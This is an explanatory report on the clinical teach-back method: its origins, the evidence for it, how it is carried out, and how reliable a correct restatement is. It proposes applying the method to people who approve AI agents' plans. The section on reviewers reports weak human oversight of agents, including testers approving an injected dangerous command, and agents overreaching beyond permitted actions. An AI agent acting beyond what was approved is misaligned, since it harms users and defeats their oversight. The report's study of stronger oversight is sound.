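# The teach-back method in medicine and its use for checking whether reviewers understand AI plans

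## What teach-back is and why it might help people who approve AI plans

Teach-back is a way for a clinician to check that a patient has understood an explanation. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to restate it in their own words, corrects anything wrong or missing, and asks again. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends that all staff who deal with patients, including those who book appointments, use teach-back with every patient, even those who seem to understand.

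Suppose a pharmacist gives a patient a new blood pressure medicine. He tells her to take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening. He adds that some dizziness is normal in the first week, but that she should call if she faints. He then says he wants to be sure he explained this clearly, and asks how she will take the tablets at home. She answers that she will take two every morning and call if she feels dizzy. She has the daily total right, but she has the timing wrong and has confused the dizziness he told her to expect with the fainting she should call about. The pharmacist explains those points again in different words and asks once more. Now she says she will take one tablet with breakfast and one with dinner, and call if she passes out.

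That exchange is invented, but AHRQ describes a real one from a pediatric office. A clinician who had decided to try teach-back on five patients asked a mother what she was going to do when she got home. She could not repeat the instructions she had just heard, but she could after a second explanation. The clinician admitted to having had no idea that she hadn't understood the first time.

Teach-back depends on patients using their own words. In a read-back, the listener repeats a message word for word so the sender can confirm they heard it correctly. But people can repeat a sentence they don't understand, and AHRQ warns that a patient who parrots the clinician's phrasing may not have understood it.

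### What patients remember and what they say they understand

Patients forget or misremember much of what clinicians tell them. In *Factors associated with patient recall of key information*, Laws, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded 189 visits by 101 patients to heart and kidney clinics and telephoned the patients about a week after each visit. The patients accurately recalled 49% of the decisions and recommendations without help and another 36% when prompted. They recalled the remaining 15% wrongly or not at all. Earlier studies had also typically put accurate recall at about half. That figure probably makes recall seem a little worse than it is, since patients remembered much more when prompted, but they don't get prompts at home when they are trying to remember instructions about their medicine.

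Recall also varied with schooling. Patients who had not finished high school freely recalled about 38% of the items, while college graduates recalled 65%. Gaps like this are partly due to differences in health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training* cites an estimate that only 12% of US adults are proficient in it. Clinicians care about this mostly because it affects adherence, how closely a patient follows the agreed treatment. As Laws and colleagues point out, patients can't follow instructions they haven't understood or can't remember. Patients who do understand the treatment may still skip it because of cost, side effects or reluctance.

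Clinicians are not good at noticing on their own when patients haven't understood. *Teach-back*, a systematic review by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, while 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

Asking patients "Do you understand?" fails because they tend to say yes whether or not they do. AHRQ's *Tool*, a handout on the method, explains that some patients are too embarrassed to admit confusion, and others wrongly believe they have understood. A kinder question might get an embarrassed patient to admit she is confused, but a patient who wrongly believes she has understood has no confusion to admit. She has to explain what she was told before anyone, herself included, can see what is missing.

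Patients often seem to think they understand when they do not. Coleman (2026), in teaching slides for clinicians, cites a review of 28 studies which found that adults in hospital knew little about their diagnoses, medicines and discharge instructions, and were poor at judging how well they understood them. Ordinary-looking words cause some of the confusion. Patients often do not know what a clinician means by "fasting", "benign" or a "negative" result, and some who say they know a term cannot then show that they do.

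### Where the method came from

The term "teach-back" is older than its use in clinics. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), developed conversation theory in the 1970s. According to *Conversation Theory (Gordon Pask)*, people learn through conversations about a subject because talking forces them to make their knowledge explicit, and the critical method is "teachback", in which one person teaches another what they have learned.

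*Styles and Strategies of Learning* (Pask, 1976) sets a demanding standard for understanding. A student has understood a topic only after both explaining it and deriving it, which means showing how it follows from other topics in the same subject. Pask mapped each subject's topics and the routes between them in advance, so that the experimenter could check the student's answers against the map. He found that students reliably retained topics they had understood by this standard, on tests two weeks or more later that asked them to explain the topics and not just recognize them.

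He also compared real teachback with a dummy version, in which students still taught the material back but only had to give a correct response, not show that they understood it. In one early comparison, using a taxonomy of imaginary animals, students who had done real teachback averaged more than 25 points out of 30 on a retention test, and students who had done the dummy version averaged about 16. Each group had fewer than ten students, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. The comparison is still a good one because both groups went through the steps of teaching the material back, which suggests that the benefit came from the listener requiring students to understand it.

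By that standard, a clinic asks patients for rather little. A patient who says "one with breakfast, one with dinner" has described what she will do without explaining why the doses should be twelve hours apart, and for her purposes she may not need to explain it.

In the 1980s the idea appeared in work on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment from knowledge that builders had extracted from the specialist and written down. This knowledge was hard to extract. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the techniques then in use, criticizes builders for relying too much on textbooks and on experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. Johnson and Johnson described one technique, teachback interviewing, in a chapter of Kidd's 1987 handbook *Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*. After listening to the expert, the interviewer explained the knowledge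 back, and the expert corrected the explanation until satisfied. This catches the interviewer's misunderstandings but not the expert's own mistakes about how he or she works, because the expert will accept a faithful restatement of them.

Health care adopted the practice later. Krames' *The teach-back method* (2015), an article from a company that sells patient-education material, lists Kidd's handbook among the earliest mentions of teach-back. According to the article, health literacy caught on among researchers and clinicians in the mid-1990s, and teach-back caught on later. It was still rare in the clinics that Laws and colleagues studied, where they counted ten teach-backs in the 189 visits they recorded in 2012 and 2013.

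The clinical method shares a name and a central idea with Pask's teachback and may descend from it, but the link is undocumented. *Training-of-trainers*, a 2014 paper on training laboratory staff, credits teachback to Pask and mentions its use with patients, but does not trace a connection between the two. Talevski and colleagues introduce the clinical method without mentioning Pask. They also had to search for it under other names, including "closing the loop", "ask-tell-ask" and "repeat back", as one might expect if clinicians had invented the practice several times and settled on a name later. Pask did apply conversation theory to medicine, but his example involved students learning to diagnose thyroid disease, not patients.

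### The reviewer's problem

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as editing files, running commands and moving data, as well as answering questions. Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. Some ask about one command at a time, and others write out a whole plan first.

In this report, the *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the *plan* is the set of actions it proposes. The *reviewer* is the person who must approve or refuse the plan before the agent carries it out. The *explanation* is whatever the reviewer hears or sees about the plan, as distinct from the plan itself.

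That last distinction is easy to miss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt asking permission to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Plans can also include too much information. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of everyday assistants that plan before acting, some participants found the plans too detailed, and the paper suggests letting users open up the details as they need them. Reviewers of long plans will therefore often work from some kind of summary.

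The best published figures on how carefully people look before they approve come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The 97% is hard to interpret because most of those commands were probably harmless and should have been approved. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and, partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check,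 so the figure may make that check look better by comparison. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also found frequent mistaken approvals in a smaller experiment, where participants supervising a simulated agent that asked about each action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%).

The rejection rate for plans is more encouraging. People evidently push back on a plan far more often than on a single command, and it would be wrong to describe plan review as reflexive clicking. What the figure leaves open is whether the people who approved the other 61% knew what they were approving. (Nor does a rejection prove understanding. A reviewer can turn down a sound plan after misreading it.)

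Asking reviewers whether they understand a plan has the same problem as asking patients "Do you understand?" In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behave. Yet almost half of the interviewees, who had to talk about it at length, described their understanding as partial or absent, and one recalled approving an action and then watching the agent do something unexpected. Among the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

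*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested comprehension directly and found that people who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the resulting code less well than people who reviewed each file. This is a correlation, and people who already understood the code may have been more willing to review it. Either way, an observer could infer very little about what a person understood from the fact that they had accepted the changes.

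A click on "approve" is thus about as informative as a patient's yes when asked whether they understand. Reviewers click it whether or not they have understood the plan. Applying teach-back would mean requiring reviewers to explain, before approving, what the planner is about to do and what it will change. If their explanation is wrong, it would be corrected and they would be asked again.

The closest clinical precedent is informed consent. A patient who consents to surgery is, like a reviewer, authorizing somebody else's plan, whereas a patient who takes tablets at home has to carry out the instructions herself. Consent is often based on a simplified account, and a patient's signature, like a reviewer's click, doesn't show that she understood the plan. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study in Romania, patients' sense of how well they understood matched their scores on a comprehension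 test only moderately, and how much medical knowledge they claimed to have did not predict those scores at all. AHRQ notes that three US healthcare quality organizations, the National Quality Forum, the Joint Commission and the Leapfrog Group, all recommend teach-back in consent discussions.

The evidence for teach-back comes from patients, so applying it to reviewers of AI plans is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weakest on who checks the explanation. A surgeon knows what the operation involves and can tell at once when a patient has misunderstood it, but it is much less clear who could do this for a reviewer.

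Teach-back takes too long to use for every approval. A developer who faces hundreds of prompts in a session won't restate each one, and would turn the prompts off if required to. But automated checks increasingly handle those small requests. Anthropic made such a check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, while still advising people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewer who has one such change to approve in an afternoon can spend two minutes describing it.

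## How a teach-back is carried out

A teach-back in a clinic also usually takes no more than two minutes if the clinician sticks to a few points. AHRQ's training module recommends covering two to four points per visit, starting with the most important, and using everyday words such as "blood thinner" for "anticoagulant". If there is more to explain, AHRQ recommends that clinicians "chunk and check", which means explaining one small piece and asking the patient to teach it back before going on. A clinician who checks only at the end may find that the patient stopped following ten minutes earlier.

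### The loop

After explaining, the clinician tells the patient the purpose of the question that will follow. A sentence like "I want to make sure I explained that clearly" presents the question as a test of the explanation rather than the patient. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, call this the framing statement. In its module, AHRQ tells clinicians to treat every wrong answer as a sign that their teaching fell short.

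The clinician has to ask a question that the patient can't answer with yes or no. For example, the clinician can ask "What will you tell your partner about this visit?" or ask how the patient will take the medicine at home. "Do you have any questions?" doesn't work, because a confused patient can just say no. Coleman also warns clinicians about nods, smiles and "mm-hmm", which people use to keep a conversation moving and clinicians mistake for understanding.

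AHRQ's module shows the difference with two scripted versions of one visit. A clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a girl named Anna, to take at breakfast, lunch and dinner for ten days. In one version, the clinician asks Anna's mother if she has any questions, and she says no. In the other, the clinician asks the mother what she needs to do at home. She gives the instructions correctly, then adds that Anna's school doesn't like to give medicines and asks if the lunchtime dose is necessary. The clinician moves Anna to two doses a day. The mother had understood the instructions, but they didn't fit Anna's day, and the clinician learned this only because the mother had to talk through them.

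The clinician listens for particular points in the patient's answer, and it helps to choose them in advance. Coleman's draft policy for hospital discharge lists three: the patient's main problem, what to do about it, and why doing it is important. In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020), nurses in a Dutch emergency department asked about the diagnosis, the treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. An *answer key* is a list like this with the acceptable content of each point. A clinician without one is easily impressed by a fluent answer that leaves something out, and Coleman notes that good verbal skills can mask a lack of understanding.

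If the patient gets something wrong or leaves it out, the clinician explains that point in a different way and asks again. According to AHRQ's module, repeating the same message doesn't work. The clinician keeps explaining and asking until the patient can describe everything correctly in their own words.

AHRQ sets no limit on the number of rounds, but some patients are too ill, tired or frightened to understand the information that day, however well the nurse explains it. Under Coleman's draft policy, staff should obtain an "acceptably safe" understanding of the key information and record a follow-up plan for any patient who can't show it.

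### An example with a blood thinner

Suppose a nurse is sending home a man who has just started taking warfarin, a blood thinner. She wants him to know four things. He should take one tablet every evening. If he forgets one and notices only the next day, he should skip it and not double up. He shouldn't take ibuprofen or aspirin for pain without asking. And he should get help straight away if his stools turn black or he has bleeding that won't stop.

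She explains all this, says that it was a lot and that she may not have put it well, and asks how he'll manage the tablets at home. He says he'll take one every evening, take two the next evening if he misses one, and watch for bleeding.

He has the dose right, but the doubling is wrong and dangerous. His remark about bleeding is roughly right but too vague to be useful, since he hasn't said what he would look for or do. He hasn't mentioned painkillers, and the nurse can't tell whether he forgot them or didn't think they were worth mentioning.

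She starts with doubling up, explaining that warfarin keeps working for days, so missing one tablet matters little, but taking two at once could thin his blood too much. If she only repeated "don't double up", he could say it back without knowing why. Then she asks what he would do if it were Wednesday morning and Tuesday's tablet were still in the box. He says he would leave it there and take Wednesday's in the evening as usual. She hasn't given him that answer, so he can't just be repeating her words.

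Next she asks what he takes when his back hurts, and he says ibuprofen. She explains that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, tells him what he can take for pain, and asks again. She also asks what kind of bleeding would make him call for help. This time he mentions black stools and a nosebleed that won't stop, and says he wouldn't wait until morning to call.

He has now got every point right, but each one only just after she raised it. She therefore asks him to go through everything again from the beginning, and stops once he can do so.

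The man may look at his leaflet while he does this. AHRQ doesn't regard teach-back as a memory test and lets patients refer to a handout, as long as they don't read it out word for word. A patient can read a line aloud without understanding it. The man will have the leaflet at home, so he needs to be able to find the answer in it and say what it means for him.

Mahajan and colleagues point out that Dutch emergency departments don't usually hand out written instructions, so their patients had to rely on memory.

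### Show-back and read-back

For some instructions, a clinician can check understanding more easily by watching the patient follow them. In a show-back, which AHRQ calls the "show-me" method, the patient might use an inhaler, or take the pills out of the bottle and show which ones he would swallow and when. AHRQ suggests this method whenever a clinician prescribes a new medicine or changes a dose, because many people who can state a dose correctly make mistakes when they demonstrate it.

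In a read-back, unlike a teach-back, the listener repeats the message exactly instead of putting it in her own words. When a laboratory phones a ward with a dangerous potassium level, the nurse who answers repeats the patient's name and the result, and the caller listens for mistakes. A paraphrase such as "quite high" would leave out the number, which the ward needs. The practice comes from aviation, where pilots repeat the instructions they receive from air traffic control. According to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*, the Joint Commission's safety goals for 2004 recommended read-back for all critical test results.

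Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three healthcare organizations. In 822 calls from the laboratory, read-back exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers then corrected. Physicians did worst, with errors in six of 95 calls. Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of staff time for each error caught. That seems a small amount of time to spend on a critical result, although the researchers counted errors in messages, not harm to patients. Read-back also can't catch a mistake the laboratory made before the call, since the nurse will just repeat the wrong number.

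### The receiver's summary in hospital hand-offs

When hospital doctors change shifts, the departing doctor describes each patient to the arriving one. The I-PASS programme sets a fixed order for this: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. AHRQ describes the last step as the arriving doctor summarizing what they heard, asking questions and restating the key actions. This is much closer to teach-back than to read-back. The arriving doctor's position is also closer to that of someone reviewing an AI system's plan, because the doctor is a professional about to take responsibility for work that somebody else has described.

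Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced I-PASS in nine children's residency programmes in the United States and Canada and compared the six months before with the six months after, covering 10,740 admissions in all. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries due to error fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if the programme was responsible for the improvement and the hospitals hadn't simply begun to admit healthier children or record fewer incidents. Still, there was no comparison group, and the nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. (The physicians who classified each incident did not.)

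It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the receiver's summary, because the I-PASS package also included a two-hour workshop, role-playing, a computer module, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a poster campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most. Receivers restated more often at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six, which suggests that restating wasn't sufficient by itself. Medication errors, the most common kind, barely changed.

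Results from a later study of 32 hospitals look similar. Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, found that the share of hand-offs in which the receiver gave a high-quality summary rose from 31% to 83%. Reported adverse events related to hand-offs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). The intervention was again a package of several measures.

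Doctors often skip the restating step when nobody insists on it. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, observed residents at a hospital that had adopted I-PASS some time earlier and found that receivers gave a summary in only 25% of hand-offs. After the team retrained the residents, 91% of hand-offs included an action list and 93% a contingency plan, but only 37% included a receiver's summary. The person giving the hand-off can supply a list or a plan alone, but a summary requires the listener to restate the information and the speaker to wait.

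### What counts as a teach-back

Researchers don't agree on which steps a teach-back must include. In *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients*, Shersher, Haines and colleagues (2021) reviewed 66 publications and found that definitions varied and often left steps implied. They argue that a definition should explicitly include the step in which clinicians tell the patient that they are checking their own communication. Seely and colleagues adopted this step in their definition. After the clinician explains the purpose of the check, the patient restates the information, and the clinician clarifies and checks again until the patient's account is adequate.

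Differences like these affect what one can conclude from a study. One of the few surgical studies that Seely and colleagues list as using teach-back gave patients a 27-item true-or-false test, showed them the corrections and had a nurse discuss the results by phone. Patients who tick "true" or "false" don't restate anything, though this may well be a good way to teach them about spinal surgery. In another study in the same review, clinicians questioned patients on essential information just before they signed the consent form, which is much closer to the loop that AHRQ describes. If only one of these procedures helps patients, the differences between them may be the reason.

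### How often clinicians use it

*Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019), a pilot study of 16 medical residents at two clinics near Atlanta, found that the residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. Seely and colleagues repeat these figures.

The 2.5% figure is small but well supported, because the researchers recorded 80 visits and heard teach-back in two of them. The 60% figure is much less reliable, because nobody asked the residents for a percentage. They reported on a questionnaire how often they asked patients to explain what they needed to know or do, choosing from never, some visits, many visits or all visits. Feinberg and colleagues equate "many" with 60% and don't explain how they arrived at the number. It may be roughly the share of residents who chose that answer, which would be a different claim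 from the one people now repeat. The safe conclusion is that many of these residents thought they did this often, but almost never did it in the recorded visits.

The residents then attended an hour of training and used teach-back in 41 of the next 78 recorded visits (53%). Their wording also improved. Before the training, one resident asked, "Can you tell me again what I just told you?", which sounds like a quiz. In a typical request afterwards, the resident admitted that they had covered a lot and then asked, "can you basically tell me what the plan is?"

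It's a large change for one hour of training, but the training included the embarrassing results from the first round, and the residents knew that the researchers would record them again. Six of the 16 still never used teach-back. The residents also didn't get to practise the hardest part of the loop, correcting a misunderstanding, because two patients replied only "I'm good" and "Everything is good" and, by Feinberg and colleagues' account, all the others answered correctly. Given how much patients usually forget, 39 correct answers and no wrong ones may mean that the questions were easy or that the residents accepted answers too readily.

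Other evidence also indicates that teach-back is uncommon, as Schillinger and colleagues found in 2003 for checks on understanding in general. Feinberg and colleagues cite US survey data in which 29% of patients said their physician had asked them to explain their care instructions. In a 2021 survey that Seely and colleagues describe, 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to do this at discharge. Here too, observation gives lower figures than self-report. The Hospitalist's *What are medicine floor patients told about their hospital discharge instructions* describes a study in which an observer followed 33 patients on the day they left hospital, and staff asked only one of them (3%) to teach anything back.

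### Time

Clinicians' most common objection is that they don't have time. AHRQ usually replies that teach-back takes about a minute and doesn't lengthen visits once it becomes routine. To support the second claim, it cites a resident whose visits got shorter as she practised teach-back, and were shorter than those of colleagues who didn't use it. But this is only one resident, who was enthusiastic about the method, and residents probably get faster with experience anyway.

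Mahajan and colleagues found that an ordinary discharge conversation in their emergency department lasted 3 minutes 11 seconds on average, and that teach-back added 1 minute 39 seconds, making the conversation about 50% longer. The shortest teach-back took 21 seconds and the longest nearly nine minutes. Coleman nevertheless cites this study to support the claim that teach-back may save time at emergency discharge. Some of the added time may have been due to the set-up, in which a nurse listened to the doctor's explanation and went over everything with the patient only after the doctor had left. A doctor who checks each point while explaining it might need less time. Feinberg and colleagues found no significant difference in the length of clinic visits with and without teach-back, though their study was too small to rule out an extra minute or two.

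AHRQ's better reply is that misunderstandings also take up time later. A patient who goes home confused may phone the clinic, miss an appointment or come back sicker. This is plausible, but the clinician who spends the extra minute and a half often isn't the one who would have taken the phone call.

### Embarrassment

The other worry is that patients will feel tested or talked down to. Shame already leads some of them to hide their confusion. For *Like a dialogue* (2016), Samuels-Kalow, Hardy and colleagues interviewed people about teach-back in the emergency department. Participants broadly supported it and thought it would help them remember things, but those with limited literacy worried that the clinician would judge them. Dread of teach-back may therefore be strongest among the patients it could help most.

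The framing statement is the standard answer to this, though Seely and colleagues claim only that it may reduce stigma. Its effect probably depends on whether the clinician believes it. If a nurse sighs at a wrong answer, the patient will know that they were the one being tested. AHRQ's module accordingly gives a good deal of advice about manner, including sitting at the patient's eye level, not appearing rushed, and describing the question as a routine safety check. Mahajan and colleagues chose nurses to conduct their teach-backs because patients tend to find nurses more approachable than doctors and might be less embarrassed to admit to a nurse that they didn't know something.

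Using teach-back with every patient also helps. If clinicians use it only with patients who seem confused, being asked becomes a sign that the clinician thinks the patient is slow. Clinicians are also bad at guessing who needs it. When the residents in Feinberg and colleagues' study chose for themselves, they used it with 37% of the men they saw and 21% of the women, and no more often with patients who had low health literacy than with anyone else.

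## How much a restatement tells the listener

A run of correct answers like the one Feinberg and colleagues recorded can't show by itself that the patients understood. Its value as evidence depends on how often teach-back gives the wrong result. A patient who understands may express herself badly and fail, in which case the clinician spends a minute on unnecessary explaining. The more dangerous error is a *false pass*, where a patient may say the right thing without understanding it, because nobody goes back to correct the misunderstanding.

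### Why explaining exposes gaps

Someone who listens to an explanation only has to follow it. She hears the steps in order and each one seems sensible, so she feels she has understood. When she explains it herself, she has to supply the steps and the connections between them, and she or her listener can notice if one is missing.

Psychologists have studied a version of this called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it experimentally in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure step by step. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote out how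 four of them work, as a chain of causes. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower. In two of the studies, they fell by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), enough to move someone from the middle of the original ratings to below about two-thirds of them.

The drop was large for causal mechanisms but small or absent for facts (such as capital cities), film plots and procedures (such as cooking pasta). That limits how far the experiments apply to clinics, because much of what patients teach back is procedure. A patient who gets "one tablet every evening" wrong has probably misheard or forgotten it. Patients are more likely to overestimate how well they understand the reasons, such as why they shouldn't double up on warfarin after missing a tablet, and they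 need those reasons when something happens that the instructions didn't cover.

The wording of a question affects which kind of knowledge it tests. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" He wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Likewise, a nurse who asks "How does your inhaler work?" may hear a perfect account of how to use it and wrongly conclude that the patient knows why he has to use it on days he feels well.

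Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, mention that people may overrate their understanding because they confuse knowing what an object does with knowing how it works, or having access to information with knowing it. Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes research in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher after hearing that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. A patient holding a leaflet and talking to a doctor who obviously understands the treatment is in a similar position, and may feel that she understands it too.

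Part of the drop in ratings comes from having to produce an explanation, and part comes from being asked twice. People often rate themselves higher the first time they are asked than the second, even if nothing happens in between, so in two of their experiments Meyers and colleagues had a comparison group copy out a text about as long as a typical explanation. According to Julianne Wilson, this group's ratings also fell, but less than the ratings of people who had to explain something. She also cites a study in which silently reflecting on an explanation lowered ratings less than writing one. Copying a text resembles a read-back, and it seems to teach people less about the limits of their knowledge than explaining does, much as Pask's students gained less from dummy teachback.

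Meyers and colleagues also had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device people had explained and for the five they hadn't. Failing to explain a zipper, for example, apparently made people doubt that they understood the other devices too. Julianne Wilson found the same thing when participants explained six of twelve devices. This complicates teach-back, because a patient who becomes less sure of herself while teaching back has learned that she knows less than she thought, but not necessarily which part she has wrong, so the listener has to work that out from what she says.

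### Explaining straight away and explaining later

Timing also affects how much people learn about their own understanding from explaining something. In *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, Thiede and Anderson (2003) ran two experiments in which college students read a series of texts. Some students summarized each text right after reading it, others wrote their summaries only after reading all the texts, and a control group wrote none. All of them rated how well they had understood each text and then took a test on it. Thiede and Anderson correlated the ratings with the test scores to measure how well students could tell what they had understood.

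In both experiments the correlation was far higher for students who wrote their summaries after a delay than for the other two groups. Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, repeated the comparison with 87 students and again found that summaries helped only after a delay. Their data suggest that students who summarized immediately judged themselves by how many details they could produce, while students who summarized later relied more on the gist, which better predicted how they would do on the test.

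Even a very short summary has this effect. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) asked students to write five keywords that captured the essence of each text. Students who wrote the keywords after a delay judged their own understanding more accurately than those who wrote them straight away or not at all. They also made better use of further study time.

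Most teach-backs in clinics happen seconds after the explanation. If patients are like these students, a patient who restates her instructions that soon may leave no better able to judge what she has missed, so clinicians shouldn't count on patients to catch their own mistakes. The immediate check can still help, because the students had no listener, while a clinician who knows the correct instructions can spot errors that the patient can't.

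The delay in these experiments was only as long as it took to read the other texts. A clinician could create a similar delay by explaining the medicine, moving on to diet and follow-up, and then coming back to the medicine. If time allows, the clinician can do this and still follow AHRQ's advice to check each chunk before going on to the next.

### What people get right on the first attempt

A *first-attempt restatement* is what a person says when they first restate an explanation, before anyone has corrected them. It is the best evidence of how well the explanation worked. First attempts are often poor even when the explainer has tried hard to be clear.

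Kripalani and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations*, simplified the consent procedure for a clinical trial, then asked people who were enrolling to teach back eight points about consent and privacy. About 40% got all eight right on the first attempt, and those with higher literacy did much better than the rest. White (2011), in *Inpatient Education of Heart Failure Patients*, reports the results for individual points, which ranged from 57% to 93% correct.

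These figures also show that the mistakes were concentrated in some participants. If mistakes on different points were independent, at most 34% of participants would get all eight points right, given a 57% chance on the hardest point and a 93% chance on each of the other seven. The real figure was about 40%. So some people missed several points while others missed none, as one would expect if literacy made a large difference. A clinic would not see this from its average score per question alone.

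Scores were lower still in a small 2008 study by Wilson and colleagues (unrelated to Julianne Wilson's work on the illusion). White describes how 30 mothers with low incomes and low literacy received handouts and spoken explanations about polio and pneumonia vaccines. The share who could then teach back an item correctly ranged from 21% to 79%, depending on the item. With so few mothers, each answer moves a percentage by more than three points, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the spread is too wide to put down to chance. A nurse could use the item scores to see which parts of her explanation to rewrite.

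The two studies had different participants, questions and standards for a correct answer, and listeners can disagree about whether an answer is good enough. These ranges therefore don't show that trial consent is easier to understand than vaccine advice.

Another frequently cited result comes from a 2011 study in which Press and colleagues taught inhaler technique to 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Talevski and colleagues report that 86% used the inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after two. The patients had to demonstrate the technique, so this was a show-back. The 86% is encouraging evidence of how quickly people can learn to use an inhaler, but it shouldn't be compared with the first-attempt figures for consent and vaccines, because it measures performance after a round of teaching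 and correction.

### The chance that someone who passes understands

A listener who hears a correct answer wants to know how likely it is that the person understands. That depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of people who understand before they answer, *s* the share of those people who pass, and *f* the false-pass rate, which is the share of people who don't understand but pass anyway. Then the chance that someone who passes understands is

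sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The top of the fraction counts the people who understand and pass. The bottom counts everyone who passes, including those who shouldn't have.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of patients understand, that 95% of those pass the teach-back, and that 30% of the others pass too. Of 100 patients, 60 understand and 57 of them pass. Of the 40 who don't understand, 12 pass. That makes 69 passes, so passing raises the chance that a patient understands from 60% to about 83% (57 out of 69).

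Of the 31 patients in this example who fail, 28 don't understand, which is about 90%. A clinician can therefore be fairly confident that a wrong answer means there is something to fix, but should be a little less confident that a right answer means the patient understands.

The formula also shows why "Do you understand?" is a bad question. If everyone says yes, *s* and *f* are both 1, and the chance that someone who says yes understands stays at 60%. "Do you have any questions?" is little better, but it is common. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood. Most did so by asking whether participants had any questions, and only 35% used teach-back.

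The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how much more often people pass if they understand than if they don't. In the example this ratio is 0.95 to 0.30, so a pass roughly triples the odds that the patient understands. The chance that a patient who passes understands also depends on how many patients understand the point to begin with. If only 20% understand a difficult point, a patient who passes has just a 44% chance of understanding it. If 90% understand an easy point, the chance is 97%. A pass is therefore least reliable for the points that people find hardest, which are often the reason for doing the check.

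The share of patients who pass also differs from the share who understand. In the example, 69% pass and 60% understand. A clinic that reported its first-attempt pass rate as its patients' level of understanding would overstate it, and by more on hard questions than on easy ones.

To measure *f* directly, researchers would need to compare the restatement with a better test of understanding, such as asking patients how they will take their tablets and then watching them fill a pillbox. But a low pass rate can set an upper limit on *f*. The pass rate is an average of *s* and *f*, weighted by how many people understand, so *f* can't be higher than the pass rate as long as people who understand pass more often than people who don't. If about 21% of mothers passed the hardest vaccine item, then at most about 21% of those who didn't understand it can have passed. The invented figure of 30% would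 be too high for that item, though it could easily be too low for a question that invites a vague answer.

### First attempts and final passes

Now suppose the clinician corrects the 31 patients who failed and asks them again. Three of them had understood all along but expressed themselves badly. If the correction works for half of the other 28, then 17 of the 31 now understand, and about 16 of those 17 pass.

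The remaining 14 still don't understand, but they have just heard the right answer. Many can repeat it, perhaps with a word or two changed, so their false-pass rate will be higher than the first time. If it rises from 30% to 80%, about 11 of them pass.

| | Patients who pass | Of those, patients who understand | Chance that a pass is deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 69 | 57 | 83% |
| Second attempt, after correction | 27 | 16 | 59% |
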